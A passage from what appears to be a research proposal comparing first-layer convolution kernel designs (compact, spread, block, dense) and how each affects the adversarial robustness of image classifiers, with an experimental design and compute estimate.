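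| First layer | Free weights per pair of channels | Width covered | Strongest possible response to a one-pixel checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact: 3 by 3 kernel | 9 | 3 pixels | Full |
| Spread: the same 9 weights with gaps of three pixels between them | 9 | 9 pixels | Full |
| Block: each of 9 weights repeated over a 3 by 3 block | 9 | 9 pixels | One ninth |
| Dense: 9 by 9 kernel | 81 | 9 pixels | Full |

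The last column compares each kernel's response with the sum of its weights' absolute values. The spread kernel's response to a checkerboard can reach this sum because its weights all land on squares of the same colour. In the block kernel, eight of the nine squares in each 3 by 3 block cancel out.

If smoothness is the cause, the block version should be more robust than the compact one, but the spread version should not. If coverage or padding is the cause, both should be more robust, since they use the same window and border. If only the dense version improves, the number of weights is the more likely explanation. The block version may lose clean accuracy because it cannot detect fine detail, so the comparison would need checkpoints of the compact network with matching accuracy.

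Each version needs both ordinary and adversarial training, because the published results differ most between the two. With ten seeds per combination, that makes 80 networks. All of them should be attacked on the same class-balanced images at several budgets, and perturbation distance should be measured on the images that the compared networks all classify correctly. The error bars should reflect variation between networks as well as between images.

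The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. Liang and colleagues needed about one hour on an A100 processor to train a face classifier and 6,000 seconds to run the Carlini–Wagner attack on the FairFace test images. If adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11 times as long as ordinary training, the 80 networks would need about 480 hours of training and 133 hours of attacks. Repeating the experiment with images of another size would at least roughly double the total, but would also test whether the effect depends on the kernel's width in pixels or on its share of the image.
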